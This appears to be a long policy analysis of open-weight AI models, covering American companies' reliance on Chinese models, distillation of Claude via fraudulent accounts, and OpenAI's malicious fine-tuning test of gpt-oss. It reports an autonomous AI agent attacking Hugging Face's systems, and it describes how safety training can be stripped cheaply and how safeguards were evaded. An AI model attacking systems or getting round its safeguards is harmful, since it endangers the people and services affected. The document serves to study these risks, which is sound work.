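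Replacing a model already in use could take months for at least one of the three companies examined. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts and the system, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

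DoorDash counted every family it had spent at least $5,000 on in computing and operating costs, so the 25 families might have cost as little as $125,000 in total. A long list of models can therefore look like deep dependence even when most of them are easy to replace. But a company under investigation has a reason to make leaving sound easy, and nobody has tested the estimate. A model is probably hard to remove because a team has adjusted its prompts, tests and other software to the model's behavior.

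Anysphere sold Cursor's Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified the base. A bank that wanted to stop using Chinese models could check its own servers and still miss one inside a product it had bought. The thinning documentation and changing licences that Laufer and colleagues found would make such a search harder. Spending records would not help much either, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which seems useful whatever one thinks of their other proposals. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and to fund American open models.

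A supplier has power over dependent customers only if it can withdraw something. Alibaba can't withdraw the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers, but it can stop publishing new versions or charge for them. The chairmen note that some Chinese developers' new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described a policy taking shape in China that would let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive in the country. If new releases stopped, a company that had built its products around Chinese models would keep the ones it had while its competitors moved to better ones. It would have time to look for another supplier, unlike a customer whose API access ends overnight.

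Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats the publication of a model as a relationship between firms, much like outsourcing, even without a contract. Companies give models away to compete for technological leadership, and they may gain influence over the companies that adopt them. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes how this can reinforce itself in China's case, as wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. But Foster also expects adopters to benefit, because they can learn from the technology and may eventually compete with its suppliers.

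### Why companies choose these models

Airbnb's chief executive preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", as The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reported. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) says Chinese models have about 90 per cent of the capability of American ones, cost less and can be customised freely. American open models can be too, but the best one ranked tenth in the latest independent comparison that the House committees used, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

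Using a Chinese model also doesn't have to mean sending data to China. The committees accept that running one on American servers greatly reduces that risk, but the model may still behave badly in ways its users haven't tested for. Researchers cited by the committees found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

In 2026 an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems. Staff tried to analyse the captured code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The AI Wire reports that the team finished the analysis on its own machines with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company subject to US trade restrictions. A defender who relied only on closed models would have had to wait for a supplier's permission.

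These are good reasons for a company to adopt an open model, whatever other companies do. The chairmen worry about the combined effect of these decisions, because if most American developers adapt Chinese models, fewer people will use, test and improve American ones. This may already be happening among the largest models. According to the AI Wire, most American open releases with more than 100 billion weights now have a Chinese base. No single company's decision to use Qwen caused that, and reversing any one of those decisions would hardly change it.

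### Do a few base releases still drive everything?

All this activity could still result from a few decisions. None of the fine-tunes of Qwen could exist if Alibaba had not published the weights. On this view, derivatives show how much a release matters, and the release is still a single moment, when the base model is published.

Data on language models strongly support this objection. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open models and counted the new derivatives of each, excluding derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only changed the file format. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives were based on Qwen models. By August, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face and Google's models had 82,506, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 more a day.

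But two years earlier Qwen had accounted for 1 per cent of new derivatives. Mistral, a French company, supplied the most popular base models around the start of 2024, and Meta's Llama took over later that year, reaching 44 per cent of new derivatives in August before falling to 11 per cent by February 2026. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research that calls developers on Hugging Face "nomadic" because they crowd around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. If Alibaba had never published Qwen, many of the people who fine-tune it today would presumably be fine-tuning another model, perhaps with somewhat worse results.

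Alibaba released Qwen through a series of decisions and could have stopped after any of them. The third generation includes 66 models, and in February 2026 six of the small ones had as many downloads as everything from six other developers combined. Alibaba did little of the work that put Qwen on personal computers. People have made 28,531 copies of Qwen models in the format that Gerganov's llama.cpp uses, and Alibaba's own team published 54 of them, about one in 500. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models and versions ready for fine-tuning, has become the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google. Many of those derivatives descend indirectly from Qwen.

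The pattern is weaker outside language models. Longpre and colleagues, who included image, speech and search models, also did a count that credited each derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model. Even on that count, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent in 2021 to more than 50 per cent in 2024. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

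A model's derivatives therefore depend on its release, but fine-tuning in general can continue as long as someone keeps publishing good base models. If a similar model is already available, withholding one mostly changes which model people build on. The exception is the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because fine-tuners would have no equivalent to switch to. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, so a government that wanted to slow the growth of new families would need to reach perhaps a dozen developers rather than the hundreds of thousands of people who upload derivatives. Several of the most important developers are in China, and the tiers that Cheung and Wang describe would let the Chinese government decide for them whether to release a model. People would still add to existing families using the files they have saved.

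## Training on a closed model's outputs, 2023 to 2026

Through distillation, a developer can reproduce part of what a model does without having its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model trained on them the student. Any model that answers customers through an API can be a teacher, so a company may lose control of some of a model's abilities even while it keeps the weights secure. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused eight Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

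### From prompts to a trained student

A developer sends the teacher model prompts that exercise the skill it wants the student model to learn, such as programming problems or customers' questions, and saves the answers. For harder tasks, it also tries to collect the reasoning that many recent models write out before a final answer, because a student can learn little from seeing only the final number in a mathematics problem.

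The developer then filters the collected answers. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests, and another model can grade answers that have no single correct form. The developer fine-tunes the student on the answers that pass. At each point in a saved answer, the student assigns a probability *q* to the token that the teacher wrote next, and training reduces the penalty −ln *q*. Raising *q* from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, cuts the penalty from 1.39 to 0.69. After many updates, the student writes much as the teacher would on similar prompts.

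In the original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student model learns from the probability the teacher model gives each possible output. If the teacher rates three possible next words at 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the student learns to match all three figures, but an API customer sees only the word the teacher produced. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* and helped build the Olmo open models at the Allen Institute for AI, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He therefore thinks "synthetic data", meaning training text that a model wrote, describes today's practice better than "distillation".

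Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Distilling another company's model involves the same steps, but the provider's terms usually forbid using its outputs to build a competitor. Providers have seldom enforced these terms. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that most start-ups and research groups have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because the abuse lies in how some companies get access, which Lambert prefers to call jailbreaking or abuse.

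Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, so a student who breaks the terms with a few thousand prompts would fall outside the definition.

Taori and colleagues at Stanford built Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and used text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. The team limited Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models.

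Alpaca tended to give short answers, as its teacher model did. It also made up facts more often than the teacher model. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

### Style without the knowledge

Some of the Berkeley researchers behind Koala had suspected that small models pick up a confident tone before they become accurate. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Without needing OpenAI's API, they gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

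About 70 people compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated roughly 70 per cent of the imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators scored no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes worse. Adding more of the same data didn't help. One imitator answered a technical question with the same layout as ChatGPT, from opening overview to closing summary, but got the substance entirely wrong.

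Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked far better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to produce 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling one test of factual recall. A model fine-tuned on those pairs came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test, whereas about 100,000 general-purpose answers had produced no gain. Starting from a larger base model also improved results much more than adding imitation data did. They concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models than to copy ChatGPT's answers.

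The study's largest student model had 13 billion weights, and the training data consisted of ordinary chat without the long reasoning that later models write. The study therefore shows that cheap, broad imitation failed in 2023, but it did not test what a stronger student could learn from better data.

### Reasoning transferred better

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, along with several smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Because DeepSeek owned R1, no other company's terms restricted this training, and DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning.

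*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company first taught a large model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward *r*, and training used the comparison with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

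Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek then added further training stages to produce R1, partly because the earlier model mixed languages and its output was hard to read.

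The students needed far less. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It treated some of Meta's Llama models in the same way. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives DeepSeek's key comparison, between two models with 32 billion weights each, as scores on AIME 2024:

- Trained directly by reinforcement learning: 47.0 per cent
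- Fine-tuned on R1's outputs: 72.6 per cent

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that this student and another with 70 billion weights also beat OpenAI's closed o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks.

The formula above suggests why the teacher helped so much. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, none is above average, so training has nothing to strengthen. A small model that solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts has only a 15 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of getting it right at least once in a group of 16, so it learns nothing from most groups. With a saved solution from R1, it has a correct example every time it trains on that problem.

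DeepSeek's result is compatible with the Berkeley one. DeepSeek started from stronger base models, trained them on worked reasoning, and tested them in the subjects that the training data emphasised. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley had also found that imitation worked when the data matched the test. But DeepSeek showed that the method could transfer a difficult and commercially valuable skill. Its figures are probably close to the most a student model can gain from a teacher of that quality, because its students were trained on worked reasoning, which companies selling closed models often hide or only summarise.

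In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert wrote that more recent open models get most of the benefit of distillation in the early fine-tuning that gives a base model its first reasoning habits. A dataset for this stage has about a million prompts. Such data helps most when a developer enters a new field, and Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories were far ahead. The developer must then produce and filter much more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before its model can compete with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because those first examples account for less of the final performance as reinforcement learning grows.

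The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to improve their student models by switching to the most capable teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better. Lambert has trained such models, but the post contains no experiment that isolates how much any Chinese model gained from training on an American model's outputs.

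### The accusations of 2026

On February 23 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had obtained access through resellers and false identities. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence" based on technical records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

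Anthropic next accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, in a letter that Reuters saw in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The American policy group SCSP's summary of the evidence, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, puts the alleged campaign at 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

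The US government also accused China-based companies of distillation on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Two days later, Anthropic published new figures and named seven laboratories. Each count in the table is a minimum number of exchanges with Claude.

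| Developer | Anthropic's February count | Anthropic's September count | Period of the September count | Named by the US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Yes |
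| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | No |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | – | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | – | Yes |

The totals cover periods too different for a simple ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 250,000 for Moonshot if that campaign lasted all three months. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

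In September Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. These customers thought they were using a Chinese model. Some requests contained confidential material, including live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

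Parts of the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. At least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later updates. Two of those eight, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies have a better case when they argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, since any such figure leaves out what another company spent to create the teacher model.

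The agencies also state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model on general sale. Lambert had judged in August that Fable 5 probably arrived too late to have influenced K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, which was Zhipu's attempt on Fable. The agencies may have evidence from other sources, but they did not publish it.

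### Replies from China and doubts elsewhere

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies on September 9. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations had no legal basis and that distillation was a common, neutral technique. The ministry pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese companies. The reply did not address the false accounts, which are Anthropic's main complaint.

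In June, before Anthropic named SenseTime, a former dean of the company's industry research institute, Tian Feng, had made an argument similar to Chen and Zhang's. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital accepts that some laboratories distilled Claude but doubts that this amounts to a national strategy. Xu visited most of China's leading laboratories and wrote about the trip in the newsletter Interconnected about four months after Anthropic's first report. The three companies that Anthropic had named by then were all independent and short of good training data. China has few firms like those that American developers pay to produce such data. Xu expected laboratories inside large technology companies to need distillation much less, because they can use data from the rest of the business.

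The later accusations count against this. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and by Anthropic's figures it collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot. Xu had conceded that the large companies might be distilling too, without being caught. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba evidently wanted Claude's outputs despite having other data, though having that data may still mean that Alibaba would suffer less from losing access.

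### Why exchanges are a poor measure

The number of exchanges does not measure how much capability a student model gained. In the Berkeley experiments, training on 6,000 examples well matched to the task produced gains that training on 100,000 general examples did not.

Lambert called the 150,000 exchanges that the February report attributed to DeepSeek negligible. Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is roughly 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in a comparable dataset for Olmo 3, and enough to improve a model noticeably. But Lambert called quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because training on answers from some teacher models unexpectedly makes a student model worse.

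Many of the exchanges were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, according to Anthropic, and Xiaomi used Claude partly to grade answers. A programming agent can also make hundreds of requests for one task. Lambert describes a kind of dataset that typically has a million prompts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 150 times that number, so it's unlikely that most of them became separate examples for one model.

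A small number of exchanges doesn't prove that little was gained. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not publish scores. To measure the gain convincingly, researchers would need to train the same student model with and without the collected data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their real models. Benchmark scores can't replace that experiment. SCSP charts the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models up to January 2025 but warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because Chinese engineers made real advances of their own.

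### Capability without published weights

Through distillation, a developer can lose control of a model's capabilities while keeping its weights private. Anthropic sells access to Claude but has never published its weights. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude's answers helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. That transfer is hard to date because Anthropic never decided to release Claude, and each request could look like ordinary work. A campaign became apparent only when Anthropic examined many requests together, and the public learned of it from Anthropic, usually after the data had been collected.

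When Alibaba publishes Qwen weights that it trained partly on Claude's answers, it makes a deliberate and irreversible release on a known date. Supporters of the one-moment claim can therefore argue that the decisive act still occurs, at a different company. But a rule that only stopped American developers from publishing weights would not prevent that release. If Alibaba kept the model private, capabilities would transfer from Claude without any publication.

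A student may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude's protections do not carry over to an unauthorised student, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges hardly mention those subjects. It argues that the student acquires general reasoning, which it can apply elsewhere. In 2023, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that imitators improved only on what their data covered. Training on reasoning data may have changed this, but Anthropic gives no figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses. A provider can concentrate on protecting its most dangerous subjects if gains stay within the subjects collected, but filtering out questions about viruses would help much less if gains spread to other subjects.

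A model trained on another model's outputs can in turn produce training data for later models. Lambert writes that Nvidia's Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo from a mixture of open and closed ones. The connection can also be indirect. Someone might use a GPT model to create examples for a small program that turns scanned pages into text, use that program to prepare a huge collection of documents, and train a new model on them. Lambert asks whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious answer.

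The companies now complaining are also part of such chains. At the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly." The US agencies list xAI's Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled. If both statements are correct, something from OpenAI's models may have reached Chinese models through xAI, without the Chinese companies sending any requests to OpenAI. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among those Moonshot distilled. Its weights are public, so OpenAI can't prevent its distillation by closing accounts.

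Ability need not decline with each round of distillation. Xu writes that a distilled student can never surpass its teacher, although its engineers may eventually do so by other means. Lambert's counterexample is a version of Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, that was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. Lambert thinks much of this lead came from distilling unreleased versions of Opus well. Filtering can have the same effect, because a student trained only on its teacher's correct answers does not have to copy the teacher's mistakes.

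### Whether providers can cut it off

A defender of closed models can answer that distillation is much harder than downloading a file. It requires a capable student model, computing power and continued access to the teacher model, which the provider controls.

In 2023, the lack of a good student model was a serious obstacle to distillation. LLaMA was the best available, and Gudibande and colleagues found it too weak. The obstacle is now minor because many capable base models are free to download. DeepSeek, which could train its own, used Qwen and Llama for its smaller students. Releasing a model's weights therefore makes later distillation easier, even from models whose own weights have not been released.

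Computing power is a stronger constraint. Fine-tuning on saved answers takes little of it, but in reinforcement learning the student model must generate its own attempts, such as the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's first run. Another model's answers can't replace them. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips and that export controls on those chips therefore limit it. Lambert agrees that restricting chips would achieve more than trying to block distillation, but sees API access as a way around a chip shortage, because the teacher model's owner supplies the computing that produces the data. Getting forbidden accounts is also far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

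Developers can cut off access to a closed model, and Anthropic has closed many accounts. It reported much larger distillation campaigns in September than in February, although it may also have become better at finding them. When it banned one large group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another group. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) is no more optimistic.

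Some defences appear to work. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker protection. One provider's defences can therefore lead a distiller to target the provider's competitors, which supports the US agencies' recommendation that companies share information. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could make stolen data less useful, but wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

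A company that lost access to a closed model would keep the answers it had already collected and could use them to train every later student model. Some answers never required an account, like the thousands of ChatGPT conversations that Gudibande and colleagues found on public websites. Xu predicts that permanently cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, after which Chinese companies would build the data industry they now lack. Xu also suggests that an American government that wants to stay ahead might do better to tolerate some distillation, because companies that rely on it may not learn how to take the lead themselves.

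Restricting who can use a model seems to offer the best protection. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the public. Any company could restrict its best model to its own products or a few vetted customers, but it would give up most of the sales that pay for the model. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will abandon its API soon.

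## gpt-oss, 2025: judging before release what later training could do

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and their licence permits almost any use. Anthropic could respond to distillation by closing accounts and tightening its safeguards, but OpenAI could do neither once people had downloaded gpt-oss. Before release, it therefore trained copies of the larger model for dangerous uses to estimate how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. This case is the best example of release as a single irreversible moment, because OpenAI treated publication as irreversible and prepared for it.

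### The worst-case test

Developers of open models had usually measured how often the version they were about to publish refused unsafe requests. But anyone with the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how the versions people eventually run will behave. Wallace and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused. They also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning, and kept the resulting models private.

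They imagined an attacker with technical experts, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous compared with the cost of training the larger model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that training at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

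The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3. The open models were DeepSeek's R1 (May 2025 update), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI also had scores from human experts on its four main biology tests.

| Biology test | Expert score | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above R1 |
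| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the other open models |
| Practical knowledge that few outsiders have | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Long written answers | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, no clear difference from the other open models |

The one-point lead over o3 is best read as a tie. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and o3 scores higher on the same test in the model card, which covers the published version. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that could slow an attacker down, and none measured whether a novice with the model's help could complete real laboratory work.

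SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles like those set in hacking competitions, then tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not seen. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

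An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help with a formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt works, and α allows for retries that fail for the same reason as the first try. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would help only as much as 10 independent ones. They estimated from the model's actual scores that it would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional puzzles. Someone searching public code for weaknesses at home could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

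### OpenAI's two reasons for publishing

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, defines a capability level called High. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed o3 below that level. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the new results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b, even after malicious fine-tuning, was below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

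The second reason was that the marginal risk looked small. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", but did not say what else contributed.

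OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools. The comparison therefore tended to exaggerate the risk that gpt-oss added, which makes the claim of low marginal risk more convincing. But the experiment did not measure the worst that anyone could do with an open model in August 2025, since a fine-tuned Kimi K2 might have scored higher than anything in the table.

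OpenAI's gpt-oss was also not far below the company's limit. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent, a closed product that it treated as having High capability in biology.

### What the reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI showed its methods to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on mistakes in laboratory procedures and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that were not available online.

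METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six and only partly addressed the other, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them.

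The result can depend on the threshold. On the test of practical knowledge, every model scored above 63 per cent, which only about one expert in five did, but none reached 80 per cent, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Readers who don't know which threshold OpenAI used can't tell whether gpt-oss passed, or by how much.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the research paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The review improved the experiment, but OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

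### The case for a threshold

Until August 5, OpenAI could still delay gpt-oss, correct it or decide not to publish it. It had postponed the release that summer, citing safety. After publication, it could not correct or withdraw the copies people had saved. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives this as the main reason for keeping the most capable models off download sites.

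The loss matters more because a test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a good result may only mean that the testers missed something. Zhang gives an example from February 2026, when Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model anyway, as a hosted service that it can still restrict or withdraw. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model could not restrict or withdraw it after release, so it needs to be more certain before it publishes.

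The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Zhipu argue in it that a capability acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one, because anyone can download the open model and the developer cannot exclude any user. This is a significant concession from Zhipu, which publishes the weights of its own models.

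### A baseline that moved during the test

The threshold argument is sound for any particular set of weights, but it does not show how much one release changes what attackers can do. OpenAI revised its assessment of this during testing.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen within weeks, and the same model would have looked more dangerous if OpenAI had finished earlier.

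This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from an attacker who already had Kimi K2. But when every developer reasons this way, the small increases add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Suppose the best open model scores 40 per cent on a test where experts score 54. Four developers in a row could each publish a model that scores four points more than the last, and the fourth would score 56, higher than the experts.

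Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases reaches a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements". A fixed ceiling at the experts' score would rule out releasing the fourth model in the example, however small its lead over the third. OpenAI did apply such a ceiling, the High level. But outsiders can't check whether a ceiling stays fixed if they don't know where it is, so METR's complaint about the undisclosed thresholds applies here too.

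A ceiling also has to bind more than one company. If one developer ignores it, that developer's model becomes part of the baseline, and the others can argue that a similar release would add almost nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek don't visibly ask what malicious fine-tuning could do to the models they publish. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. DeepSeek's R1, one of the models that made gpt-oss look safe to publish, had apparently never gone through a test like the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

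### Why a test of one model does not cover its derivatives

Safety evaluations apply to a specific set of weights. Toh and Jain point out that a model that passes can have derivatives that would fail, and that nobody has to test those derivatives before people use them. Safety training is easy to undo. In one study they cite, researchers removed it from a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing.

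People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The *Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models more willing to answer dangerous requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to take notes could do this without noticing, because it would have no reason to test the model on such requests.

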